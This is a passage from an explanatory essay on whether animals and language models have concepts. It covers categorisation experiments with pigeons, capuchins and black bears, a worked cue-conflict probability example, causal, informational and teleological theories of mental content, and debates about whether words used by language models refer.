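Pigeons trained on one picture per category learned quickly, but their training barely helped them sort new pictures. Pigeons trained on 12 per category took much longer to learn and then did far better on new pictures. If the birds had only memorised their training pictures, they would have scored about 25% in every row of the last column. The improvement with more training pictures would make sense if the birds compared each new picture with those they remembered, because a bird that remembers more pictures of cats is more likely to remember one that resembles the new picture.

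Pigeons can learn to sort photographs without seeing any of them twice. In one experiment, pigeons saw 2,000 photographs over 50 days, each only once, and averaged 70% correct over the last ten days. Other pigeons alternated between a fixed set of 40 pictures and sets they would never see again, and ended up at 85% correct on the fixed set and 66% on the others. Pigeons seem to remember individual pictures whenever that helps, and to sort less accurately when they can't.

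### A telltale feature

A pigeon could also pass a transfer test by pecking whenever it saw a visual feature that most pictures of trees share. Herrnstein and colleagues looked through their slides and couldn't find one. Trees in the pictures did not have to be green, leafy, woody or branching, and many pictures without trees contained green, leafy or woody things. They thought the category of trees was more like what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which members share overlapping features but no feature is common to all of them.

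The researchers' failure to find a feature is only weak evidence that the pigeons weren't using one, because people may not notice what a pigeon notices. The feature also wouldn't have to be in every tree, since the pigeons made mistakes, and a bird could do fairly well with a feature that was merely common in pictures of trees. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) concluded from their own experiments that pigeons probably reduce picture categories to a few visual features or dimensions.

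In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained seven capuchin monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people. After training on between 20 and 100 examples, all seven responded correctly to new slides the first time they saw them. Three of the monkeys then did well with a different collection of slides, so the result didn't depend on a quirk of the original set. But after examining the monkeys' errors in detail, the researchers began to doubt that the monkeys had the concept of a person.

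Errors can be more informative than correct responses. A monkey that relies on a colour or shape common in photographs of people will get most slides right, as would a monkey with the concept of a person. But it will also respond to pictures of other things with that colour or shape, and miss people who lack it. According to Allen and Hauser, D'Amato and Van Sant admitted that they could not tell responses based on a concept from stimulus generalisation, and thought that more experiments of the same sort were unlikely to help. That was too pessimistic, because experimenters can choose pictures for which the two explanations predict different responses.

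### How much a test can show: a worked example

Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at pictures of trees. In the training pictures, trees usually have a rough, mottled texture that other things usually lack. The bird may have memorised the pictures, it may be relying on the texture, or it may have a category of trees that does not depend on texture. The experimenter now shows it 40 new pictures, and it classifies 32 correctly.

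If the bird had only memorised the old pictures, it should be right 50% of the time. If it goes by the texture, it should be right 80% of the time, because the texture is a reliable guide in 80% of the pictures. Suppose that a bird with the category would also be right 80% of the time, because it overlooks some trees that are small or half hidden. When each picture gives a probability p of a correct response, the probability of exactly 32 correct responses out of 40 is

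P(32 correct) = C × p³² × (1 − p)⁸,

where C is the number of ways to choose which 32 pictures the bird gets right. C is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when one divides one probability by another. Comparing the category with memorising gives

(0.8³² × 0.2⁸) / (0.5³² × 0.5⁸) = 1.6³² × 0.4⁸ ≈ 3,400,000 × 0.000655 ≈ 2,200.

The score is therefore about 2,200 times as probable if the bird has the category as if it memorised the pictures. But the score is equally probable whether the bird has the category or is responding to texture, because both explanations predict 80%. Another 400 pictures of the same sort wouldn't help distinguish these two explanations.

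What the experimenter needs is a cue-conflict test, with pictures in which the usual cue and the kind of thing come apart. Half of the new pictures could show trees with smooth bark against snow, and the other half gravel and rough stone walls with no tree in sight. A bird that goes by the texture should now be wrong most of the time. Say it is right on 20% of the pictures, because it sometimes slips, while a bird with the category is still right on 80%. If the pigeon gets 16 out of 20 correct, the ratio is

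(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / (0.2¹⁶ × 0.8⁴) = (0.8 / 0.2)¹² = 4¹² = 16,777,216.

Twenty well-chosen pictures thus favour the category over the texture by about 17 million to 1, whereas 40 ordinary ones did not distinguish between the two. Even someone who initially thought the texture a thousand times more likely should now favour the category by about 17,000 to 1. Ants face a natural version of this test when a living nestmate is daubed with oleic acid, and they respond to the acid by carrying the nestmate off.

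The calculation multiplies the probabilities for single pictures, which assumes that the trials are independent: under a given explanation, the bird's success with one picture doesn't change the probability of its success with another. Real experiments can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the 20 pictures were really ten pairs of nearly identical shots, and the bird always treated both members of a pair alike. It would then have got eight pairs right and two wrong, and the ratio would be 4⁶, or about 4,100 to 1. Changes in a bird's mood can also make trials dependent. In the experiments with real trees and water, the pigeons' pecking tended to slow down or drift during a session.

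The ratio of 17 million to 1 compares the category with only one feature. Some other feature, such as a pattern of dark vertical lines, might predict 80% on both tests, and then the 60 pictures would not count against it. To rule it out, the experimenter would have to think of that feature and choose pictures in which only the feature or only a tree appears.

### Overall resemblance

A cue-conflict test is harder to design for a bird that judges a picture by its overall resemblance to the trees it remembers. Pictures in the same category also tend to look alike, and pigeons notice the similarity. Zentall and colleagues describe an experiment in which some pigeons learned to peck a different key for cats, flowers, cars and chairs. Others saw the same pictures but had to learn arbitrary groups, each with equal numbers of all four. After more than five weeks, the pigeons learning real categories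 were right 79% of the time, and the others 44%.

Pigeons group pictures by category even when doing so loses them food or time. In another experiment, each bird earned food for pecking at 12 pictures from one category, such as 12 cars. It earned nothing for pecking at 48 other pictures, which included 12 different cars as well as people, flowers and chairs. If all 48 had looked equally unlike the rewarded cars, a quarter of the mistaken pecks should have gone to the other cars. On average, 43% of mistaken pecks went to pictures from the rewarded category.

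Zentall and colleagues concluded that concepts are rooted in perceived similarity, for people as well as pigeons. On their view, an animal acquires this kind of concept through overall resemblance, so evidence that a pigeon relies on resemblance does not count against its having the concept. Allen and Hauser think such evidence counts heavily against it, because they require a representation that abstracts from appearances. Both sides can accept every score reported so far, but they disagree about whether such scores are enough to show that an animal has a concept.

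One way to make progress is to use a category whose members don't look much alike. Vonk, Jett and Mosteller (2012), in *Concept formation in American black bears, Ursus americanus*, tried this with Brutus, Bella and Dusty, three captive siblings in Alabama. The bears saw two photographs at a time on a touchscreen and earned food by touching the right one with a nose or paw. The tasks varied in how much the members of the rewarded category resembled one another. Black bears look fairly similar, carnivores less so, and animals in general hardly at all. When a bear reached 80% correct in four sessions in a row, or 90% in two, it moved on to a completely new set of photographs for the same task. These were the scores in the first session with each of two new sets, with 20 pairs to a session:

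| Rewarded pictures | Brutus | Bella | Dusty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bears, against humans | 75%, then 60% | 70%, then 65% | 70%, then 70% |
| Carnivores, against other animals | 80%, then 60% | 70%, then 75% | 85%, then 65% |
| Animals, against things that are not animals | 45%, then 55% | 65%, then 80% | 65%, then 90% |

The bears also learned to tell polar bears from other bears and primates from hoofed animals. Across all five tasks, they scored 75% or more in 15 of their 33 first sessions with a new set. A bear that guessed would score that high in only about one session in 50, so luck can't explain the results as a whole. But scores varied from set to set, and Brutus never learned the general category of animals. Dusty did best at this task even though it was the first one he learned.

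Dusty's 90% is the most impressive score, because a snake, an owl and a cockroach look so different. However, he didn't need to find a feature common to all animals. Remembering a wolf and a horse from earlier sets would have helped him with a fox and a cow, and Vonk and colleagues allow that similar species may have made the new sets easier. The bears certainly remembered individual pictures too. When the researchers jumbled old pictures from all five tasks, so that the rewarded ones no longer formed a category, Dusty scored 95% in his first session and Bella 75%. With new pictures jumbled in the same way, none of the bears did clearly better than chance.

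The bears needed between 36 and 45 sessions to learn this last, jumbled set. Vonk and colleagues took this as further evidence that the bears used categories, since they usually learned faster when the rewarded pictures belonged together. But each bear took even longer to learn at least one set that did form a category. Vonk and Leete (2017), in *Carnivore Concepts*, concede that a bear could tell black bears from humans by their long snouts and dark fur. They also report that a later analysis of the errors found no feature that the bears used consistently. The bears did tend to avoid atypical members of a category, such as insects among animals, as one would expect if they compared each picture with a typical member.

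### Lea's criterion

In 1984, the psychologist Stephen Lea proposed a stricter criterion. An experimenter teaches an animal a new response to some members of a class, then tests whether it responds the same way to the others without further training. To meet the criterion, the animal must extend the response to more members than resemblance alone would explain. The idea is that something in the animal links the members of the class, so that it applies what it learns about a few of them to the rest. For example, a horse would behave this way if it learned from one harmless encounter that bears by the river ignore horses, and then relaxed at the smell and growl of a bear as well as the sight of one.

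In 1988, William Vaughan tested whether pigeons could learn to group pictures without relying on resemblance. He showed them 40 slides of trees, divided arbitrarily into two sets, and rewarded them with food only for pecking at slides from one set. Once the birds had learned this, he repeatedly swapped which set earned food. After many swaps, a pigeon needed to see only a few slides following each new swap before it responded correctly to the rest. Since every slide showed a tree and the sets were arbitrary, the birds could not have generalised from the look of those first few slides. They seem to have learned which slides were rewarded together.

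This is good evidence for a link between the members of a set, but the link came only from their shared history and had nothing to do with trees. A pigeon can therefore meet Lea's criterion for a class that doesn't match any kind of thing in the world, so meeting the criterion can't be enough for having the concept of a tree. Pigeons don't always meet it either. In a later experiment, birds that had learned to classify 48 items learned new responses to four of them. Their responses to the other 44 then fitted the original training better than the new training.

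### Perceptual, associative and relational concepts

The pigeons that sorted trees had learned a different kind of class from the pigeons that kept track of Vaughan's arbitrary sets. Zentall and colleagues call a class perceptual if its members belong together because they look (or sound, or smell) alike, as most cats do. They call it associative if the animal has learned to connect its members with the same thing. For English speakers, a chair, the spoken word "chair" and the written word form an associative class, although they don't resemble each other. Zentall and colleagues give the example of a child who was frightened by a dog and then becomes anxious when someone mentions one.

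Pigeons can form simple associative classes. In one experiment, they learned to choose a circle after seeing either a red light or vertical lines, and a dot after seeing either a green light or horizontal lines. They then learned to choose blue after the red light and white after the green light. When they next saw the vertical lines and had to choose between blue and white, most tended to choose blue, treating the lines like the red light even though they had never learned this combination.

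A chain of associations may be enough to produce this result. On one account, red and vertical lines both make the bird expect the circle. When the bird later learns to choose blue after red, red still makes it expect the circle, and it learns to connect that expectation with blue. The vertical lines then produce the same expectation, so the bird chooses blue. If this is right, the class depends only on a shared expectation. That would still be an advance on the horse that reacts separately to a bear's smell and shape, because what the horse learned about the smell would not affect its reaction to the shape.

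Relational concepts depend on how things relate to one another, and the standard example is same and different. A red circle belongs with "same" when it appears next to another red circle and with "different" when it appears next to a blue one, so an animal can't find the right response by remembering or examining items one at a time. Blaisdell and Cook (2005) taught pigeons to judge whether two items were the same or different, and the pigeons could then do this with items of new colours, shapes and sizes. Researchers had long found it difficult to get such results from pigeons, though the parrot Alex could answer questions about sameness in English.

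Because the items were new, the pigeons probably had not memorised particular pairs. They may have responded to uniformity, since two identical items look more uniform than two different ones. But uniformity is a relation between the parts of a display, so a bird that detects it in unfamiliar items is responding to more than the appearance of any one item. According to Vonk and Leete, no one had yet given black bears such a test by 2017.

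### Sorting distributors by shape

Whether a part is a distributor also depends on its relation to other parts, because it depends on what the part does for the spark plugs. You can't see that when the part is lying on a bench. Allen and Hauser imagined a person who sorts distributors by shape without knowing what they are, in reply to the pigeon experiments. That person relies on a family resemblance among the shapes, as Herrnstein and his colleagues thought pigeons do when they sort trees.

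Accepting a solid plastic model of a distributor would not show that this person lacks the concept, because a good enough model would fool a mechanic too. Allen and Hauser point out that nobody tested whether the pigeons would make a similar mistake with accurate models of trees. The mechanic and the sorter differ in what use they can make of a part once they have recognised it. The mechanic expects a car without a distributor not to start, and will stop calling the model a distributor on finding that it is solid plastic, whatever its shape, while the sorter has no reason to do either.

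A mechanic and someone who has only learned to sort distributors from other objects can both recognise distributors, but only the mechanic recognises them as distributors. Pigeons can likewise recognise trees in photographs. Allen and Hauser argued that sorting pictures is not enough to show that pigeons recognise trees as trees, though they did not rule it out. An animal may also sort photographs without taking them to be pictures of anything. Vonk and Leete report good evidence that one black bear could match pictures to the objects in them, but they think it remains unclear how far animals understand that pictures represent things.

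The imaginary pigeon that scored 16 out of 20 on the cue-conflict pictures is in much the same position as the sorter. It may know very well what trees look like, in snow, at a distance, and with or without rough bark. But the test did not require it to know that a tree is somewhere to perch, or that a hawk may be sitting in one.

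## Theories of what a reliable response is about

Suppose the horse does have an internal representation, a state R in its brain that comes on when it smells bear and makes it snort and run. R comes on just as reliably when the horse's owner approaches in a coat that has lain on a bearskin. The natural reading is that R means "bear", so the horse is mistaken about the coat. But perhaps R means "bear or bear-scented coat", or just "that smell", and in either case the horse is right.

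In philosophy, a state's content is what the state is about. Several philosophers have tried to explain what gives a state like R its content without appealing to an interpreter, since nobody looks inside the horse and assigns R a meaning. Their theories differ on whether the horse has made a mistake and, in a similar way, on what the word "bear" means when a language model uses it.

### Room for error

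The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* supports this idea with the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, so resemblance can't settle which twin it is of. It is a photograph of Judy because she was part of what caused it.

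However, the theory rules out mistakes when it is applied to R. Let C be everything that can switch R on, including bears, droppings and coats. If R means "something in C is here", then R is correct every time it comes on, because only something in C can switch it on. Anything the horse seems to get wrong can be added to the list in this way and counted as right. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the state means "fly or bee", the frog is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with an "or" in it).

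Reading R as "that smell" has much the same effect, because the coat does have the smell. The horse would be wrong only if something other than the smell switched R on, such as an electrode in its brain.

A state that can't be wrong is about things only in the way that smoke is about fire. Spots can mean that Colleen has measles only if she does have measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well, in which case it is false. Thoughts can be false in the same way, so a theory that leaves no room for error doesn't explain how the horse could have thoughts about bears.

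R can have an unwanted cause without being a mistake, though. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make people think of a dog, but they don't mistake the question for a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives this as a reason to doubt that the disjunction problem is simply the problem of how beliefs can be false. Similarly, a horse that runs from fresh droppings need not mistake them for a bear. So if R means "bear", a theory of content should count the reaction to the coat as an error, but not the reaction to fresh droppings when the bear that left them is still close by.

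In 1977, Dennis Stampe proposed that a state is about only what causes it under normal conditions. This excludes a coat that switches R on because it has lain overnight on a bearskin. But even under normal conditions, a bear switches R on through its smell, so the proposal doesn't show that R is about the bear rather than the smell.

### Dretske: what the horse learned

Fred Dretske started from the mathematical theory of information. In his 1981 version, a state R carries the information that a bear is nearby only if, given the background conditions,

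P(bear nearby | R) = 1.

Once there are bear-scented coats around, the probability is below 1 and R no longer carries this information. Dretske's solution was to look at the period when the creature learned to respond. In the standard example, a teacher trains someone to respond to dogs by showing them only real dogs in good light, with no foxes or papier mâché dogs. During this training, the learner's state acquires the function of indicating dogs. If a fox triggers the state after the training ends, the state is false.

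The horse could have learned in the same way. Suppose that as a foal it smelled bear only when a bear was close, and that the herd ran each time. R then acquired the function of indicating bears. When the coat switches R on years later, R wrongly represents a bear as being close.

Fodor objected that this depends on what the foal happened to meet during training. If the coat had turned up on the last day, it would have switched R on too, so one could just as well say that the foal learned to respond to bears or bear-scented coats and happened to meet only bears. With a human learner, the teacher's intention to teach about dogs and not foxes could fix the content, but the theory was supposed to explain content without taking anyone's thoughts for granted. It is also hard to say when learning stops, since a horse that calms down after meeting twenty harmless coats is presumably still learning.

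Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) suggests a reply, because it ties a state's content to the reason the state came to control movement. R came to trigger flight because of what it indicated when the horse was a foal. No coats were involved, and it doesn't matter what would have happened if one had turned up. This seems to me a reasonable answer about the coat, but it doesn't help with the smell, because R indicated the smell throughout the foal's training at least as well as it indicated bears. A horse that had also learned about bears by sight and hearing would be a clearer case, because a bear would have been present every time R came on, while no one smell or shape would have been.

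The dissertation *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible, and that Fodor's alternative also has trouble accounting for error.

### Fodor: which connection depends on which

Fodor's alternative ignores history and asks which of R's causes depends on which. According to his theory of asymmetric dependence, R means "bear" if three conditions hold:

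1. It is a law that bears cause R.
2. For any Ys that are not bears, if Ys as such actually cause R, then their causing R depends asymmetrically on bears' causing R.
3. The dependence in condition 2 is synchronic, meaning that it holds at one time, rather than being a matter of which connection came first.

Under the second condition, the connection between coats and R depends asymmetrically on the connection between bears and R if breaking the bear connection would also break the coat connection, but not the other way round. The third condition excludes dependence that is only historical. Pavlov's dogs salivated at the bell only because food had made them salivate before. If that history counted, Fodor's theory would wrongly imply that salivating means "food".

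For the horse, the result depends on how the connection between bears and R is broken. If the horse lost its sensitivity to the compounds in the scent, neither bears nor coats would switch R on. If all bears instead began to smell like deer, they would no longer switch R on, but the old coat still would, because it would still have the old smell. So both effects depend on the connection between the smell and R, and the coat's effect doesn't depend on the bears'. By Fodor's conditions, R means the smell, and the horse's response to the coat is not a mistake.

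The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection about dogs and the patterns they produce on the retina. If the objection succeeds, the theory implies that every perceptual state is about stimulation. A defender can reply that this horse is unusually limited. If R also responded to the look of bears, their growls and their tracks, it would not depend on any single stimulus. The stimuli that could reveal a bear would form an open-ended list, whereas "bears cause R" is one simple law. But then the simple law may not be fundamental either. If bears changed their smell, shape and voice overnight, a recording of an old growl would still switch R on. There might then be no connection on which all the others depended, in which case R would have no content under the theory.

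Another objection is that the theory doesn't explain why foxes can cause R only because dogs can. R is a pattern of activity in neurons, and many things might cause it whether or not dogs do, including an electrode. Saying that people mistake foxes for dogs doesn't explain the dependence, because it assumes that R already means "dog". Fodor can reply that he offered a sufficient condition for content that mentions only causes, and that psychologists can find out what sustains the dependence. That is a fair reply, but if electrodes can induce almost any brain state directly, few states will meet the condition.

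Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) uses rates instead of dependence. It applies only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical compounds, and holds that a mental term refers to the kind whose members cause it most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of encounters. Suppose the horse has come near ten bears, and R came on seven times because three of the bears were downwind. It has also come near 200 deer, and R came on twice. Bears cause R more efficiently than deer, at 70% compared with 1%. R can't refer to bear-scented coats, because they aren't a natural kind. But the compounds in the scent probably are natural kinds, and if they switched R on every time they reached the horse's nose, their rate is 100% and R refers to them rather than to bears.

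### Millikan: what the alarm is for

A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure, and people can use it to measure either. In a thermometer it indicates temperature because that is its function there. Ruth Millikan proposed that natural selection gives states in animals functions too, without a designer. On her view, a state's content depends on what had to be true for the animal's response to it to have the effect that explains why natural selection preserved that response.

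Running away helped the horse's ancestors when a bear was near, and the smell on its own never hurt a horse. So on Millikan's theory, R means that a bear is near, and the horse is wrong about the coat. It also doesn't matter how often R is wrong. Horses might run from nothing 99 times in 100, and R could still have the function of getting them away from bears if the hundredth run saved their lives. Dretske's theory requires a period in which R was a perfect guide, whereas Millikan's requires only enough past successes to explain why horses still have the response.

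Fodor doubted that natural selection could make such fine distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his worry with rabbits that freeze because certain neurons fire when they see a dog. These rabbits leave more offspring. But they survive by freezing at anything that looks like a dog, and their genes spread just as well whether we describe the neurons as detecting dogs or things that look like dogs. Likewise, the horse's ancestors that escaped bears all did so by reacting to a smell.

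Millikan, and Karen Neander after her, replied that only dogs explain why the rabbits did better, because look-alikes don't eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar answered that if what the neurons mean depends on what explains the rabbits' success, they should mean something like "predator of such-and-such a sort", because it did not matter to the rabbit's survival that the predator was a dog.

The dispute about smell is partly about which component has the function. When the coat arrives, the horse's nose performs its function of detecting certain compounds, but the alarm as a whole fails in its function of getting the horse away from bears. A state early in the process could therefore be about the smell while R is about the bear.

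Agar's point is harder to answer. The heart-rate results suggest that the smells of bear and lynx may set off the same alarm in dogs. If they do, the alarm helped the dogs' ancestors in the same way in both cases, and it seems to be about predators in general. R would be about bears in particular only if it led the horse to do something that helps with bears but not with wolves, such as avoiding the berry patch in the weeks when bears feed there. The vervets' eagle alarm could likewise mean "eagle" or "danger from above". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers now apply theories of this kind directly to animal signals, without deriving the signals' content from mental representations.

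Fodor also thought that natural selection was too coarse a process to shape individual representations. It can enlarge a brain or dedicate a region to faces, but people can think about skyscrapers and film stars, which their ancestors never encountered. Defenders of the theory can reply that selection produced a capacity to learn, and that the states this capacity produces get their functions from the capacity's own function. On this view, a horse that learned to fear bears could have a state whose function is to avoid bears. But defenders then have to explain what the horse learned, which again raises Fodor's question about the coat on the last day of training.

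### The word "bear" inside a language model

A language model that takes only text also has internal states, and some of them activate when the word "bear" appears. The word has the same role as the smell, because it is what reaches the system. Bears are at best an earlier cause, because people met bears and wrote about them.

Dretske's standard is too strict for such a model. The word "bear" appears in its training text in fairy tales, toy catalogues and reports on falling share prices, and no teacher removed these misleading cases. Given the word, the probability that the text is about a real bear is therefore well below 1. Under Fodor's conditions, the state seems to be about the word rather than the animal, just as the response in the earlier case seemed to be about the smell. The string "bear" would still activate the state if every bear vanished. But bears can activate it only through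 the string, so they would no longer do so if the model stopped responding to the string.

If a state's function determines what it is about, the answer may depend on how the model was trained. During pretraining, the training algorithm keeps whatever helps to predict the next token, so the state's function seems to concern text alone. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Mollo and Millière that posttraining changes this. When people rank a model's answers, they prefer answers that are both true and well written. The algorithm then keeps a state because it helps produce true answers about bears, and the state can acquire the function of carrying information about bears.

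Ranking a model's answers raises almost the same problem as the rabbit case. The people who rank the answers can reward only what looks true to them, and an answer about bears may look true without being true. One might say, as Millikan said of dogs, that the reason for ranking answers is to get true ones, so answers that only look true don't count. With a model, unlike a rabbit, someone's reasons could settle which answers count. Millière and Buckner allow that designers' intentions may assign functions to some artificial systems. The drawback is that the state would then have its content because people arranged it, as a road sign does.

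### The octopus and the relations among words

Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two castaways and whose only contact with bears is through words. They claimed that one can know, before testing any system, that a system trained only on form, meaning the words themselves, has no way to learn meaning. In 1990, Stevan Harnad gave the name "grounding problem" to a related difficulty, that nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary that explains words only by other words.

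The bear's attack on the castaway is the second of two tests for the octopus. *To Dissect an Octopus* also describes the first, in which she builds a coconut catapult, sends her friend detailed instructions and asks what the friend thinks. An octopus that has learned from small talk could pass as the friend by vaguely praising the catapult, but a vague reply would not be enough when the bear attacks.

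The story tests only whether the octopus can give advice about a bear, though, not whether it can pick one out. Somebody who has read a great deal about bears, sticks and rope might give excellent advice and still not recognise a bear. Conversation over a cable would therefore not reveal whether the octopus lacked the connection between words and things.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, denied that words get their meaning from their connection to things in the world. People understand "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", though the first is impossible and nobody has made the second. "Postage stamp" does have examples, but they don't determine its meaning either. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Very roughly, a thing is a postage stamp if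 you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts. Newton's f = m × a relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining them, and most people who understand it can say little about what any of the three ultimately is. A model can learn such relations from text because people who had the concepts wrote the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They conclude that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but may know other parts well.

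Their examples are persuasive about stamps and accordions, but "bear" is a harder case. Knowing that bears hibernate, eat salmon and frighten campers counts as knowledge about bears only if the word "bear" refers to bears. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the stuff in its rivers is a compound XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, speakers on both planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. So relations among words can match perfectly without settling what the words refer to. *Large Language Models Understanding* makes a similar point with its argument about two communities that share a vocabulary.

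Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They also cite research in which a few examples connected to the world were enough for a language model to align its own structure with the world's. If that generalises, an octopus shown a coconut, a stick and a palm tree might soon work out what other words refer to.

Millière and Buckner list further objections. If a concept's meaning depends on its whole network, any change to the network might change every meaning in it. It is also unclear how relations among concepts could make a thought true or false. Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, included links to perception and action in a concept's role, and a text-only model doesn't have these links in any straightforward sense. Perhaps most important for models, correlations between words may not amount to inferences.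 The theories in this section don't settle whether having a concept requires inferences.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that reference matters and argue that models may achieve it without needing anything extra. They begin with a picnic at which ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, while your friend Luke texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

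Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. The name "Peano" in his text still refers to Peano, because Luke picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If Luke's beliefs fixed the reference, the name would refer to Gödel, who fits the description in that sentence. Putnam's example of elms and beeches extends this to general terms. Many English speakers can't tell the two trees apart and believe the same things about both. But if such a speaker points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so the speaker's word "beech" refers to beeches. The speaker relies on the word's history and on experts who can tell the trees apart.

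Philosophers call this view externalism, because what fixes reference lies outside the speaker's head. Cappelen and Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that you can't find out what "Paris" is about by looking only at someone who says "John is in Paris". Mandelkern and Linzen apply the same reasoning to training text. The word "bear" in that text has a history that leads back to bears, and this history can fix what the word refers to even if the model doesn't know it. The same would be true of the octopus, since the castaways' words already referred to things when it overheard them.

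It follows only that a lack of contact with the world doesn't rule out reference. Whether models' words do refer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. To make it plausible that reference doesn't require contact with the world, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber where he can only read and write messages on a screen. If Izzy learned to chat normally and then wrote about Peano, most people would agree that he was referring to Peano. But Izzy is human, and a sceptic may suspect that the example works because we assume he means something by what he writes.

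This suspicion leads to the main objection, that a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that externalism doesn't remove this requirement. You can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that some minimal intention to go along with other speakers may be necessary. They only warn against demanding more of models than of small children, who can refer to things long before they can think about reference.

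Others argue that models can refer without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build models to continue the patterns of past use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. These replies work better for old words than for new ones, which have no earlier use to continue. Lederman and Mahowald note that models seem able to name things they have just invented, such as a part of a picture made of typed characters.

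### Adding pictures

Bender and Koller's claim was only about systems trained on form alone, so it does not cover models that also take images. A bear is among the causes of a photograph of a bear, just as Judy is among the causes of her photograph. The photograph therefore connects the model to bears in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. If the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had a camera, it might well be able to identify a coconut.

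Pictures make a real difference on Fodor's theory, because the model's state no longer depends entirely on the string "bear". But they also raise the disjunction problem. Photographs labelled "bear" include statues, costumes and stuffed toys, so the state could mean "bear" or "bear-shaped thing". Pictures also give a model roughly what Herrnstein's pigeons had, and the pigeons' good sorting did not show that they recognised trees as trees.

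If Mollo and Millière are right about function, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A camera, for example, has direct causal contact with bears, but nobody thinks it has thoughts about them. Representation depends instead on whether training selected the model's states for getting things right about the world. A text-only model trained for factual accuracy could therefore represent the world, while a model trained only to predict the next patch of an image might not.

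### Six positions on language models

In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models, the section on meaning mentions a 2022 poll in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The two halves may not have been disagreeing about one thing. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds a sixth:

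| Position | Do models grasp relations among words? | Do their words refer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because their internal structure matches the structure of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because their words have the right history |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots that learned from human feedback |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and history |

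Søgaard puts Bender and Koller in the first position, Piantadosi and Hill in the second, Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth, and Mollo and Millière in the fifth. He defends the sixth. He suspects that people in the first position really hold the second, because models are too small to have memorised all their training text and have to infer much of what they write.

Søgaard supports the third position by pointing out that researchers can match the internal representations of words in one language with those in another, and extract a bilingual dictionary, without telling the program which words correspond. They can also match representations of words with representations of images. These matches would be hard to explain if the models had learned only quirks of English or German. But matching "bear" with "Bär" connects a word with a word, and an image model supplies only another representation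 of bears. Søgaard calls this weak reference, to distinguish it from reference to the world itself.

Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a model that is already so good that training it on human feedback changes nothing. The resulting chatbot has exactly the same parameters as the original model, but on the fifth position only the chatbot's words refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. I am less sure, because externalists already accept that history can make such a difference. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and speakers on Twin Earth refer to XYZ however much they resemble us. The example does show that, on the fifth position, two models can differ in whether their words refer without differing in what they can do.

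He objects that the fourth position is too generous. Suppose two models both predict "door" after "Benny slams the", but one has connected doors with slamming and the other with Benny. Their words have the same history, so by the fourth position's standard neither understands "door" better than the other. One could even say that a model refers when it has learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that such a model doesn't take part in conversation normally enough to belong to a community of speakers. They could also accept the Benny case, since they set out to explain what words refer to, not how well anyone understands them.

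Søgaard holds that different words can get their reference in different ways. He suggests that internal structure naturally suits colour words, and history suits proper names. "Bear" probably needs both. Its history determines which animal it refers to, as with "elm" and "beech", but a model that had only that history would be in Luke's position with regard to bears.

### Content without a concept

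A person can refer to something while knowing very little about it. Luke can say something false about Peano even though he can't answer any other question about him. An English speaker who can't tell a beech from an elm still refers to beeches, but on a demanding view of concepts has at most a thin concept of a beech. A thermometer has the function of indicating temperature, and can indicate the wrong temperature if it breaks, but it has no concept of temperature. So a theory of content may explain what a state or a word is about without establishing whether it is a concept.

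The same holds for the horse. Even if Millikan is right that R means that a bear is near, R could do nothing except make the horse run, as in the simplest description of the horse. It would then not connect the scent of a bear with the sight of one, or lead the horse to watch the river. The three families of theories of concepts differ on which of these further abilities matter, but most versions require R to do more than set off a single response for the horse to have a concept.

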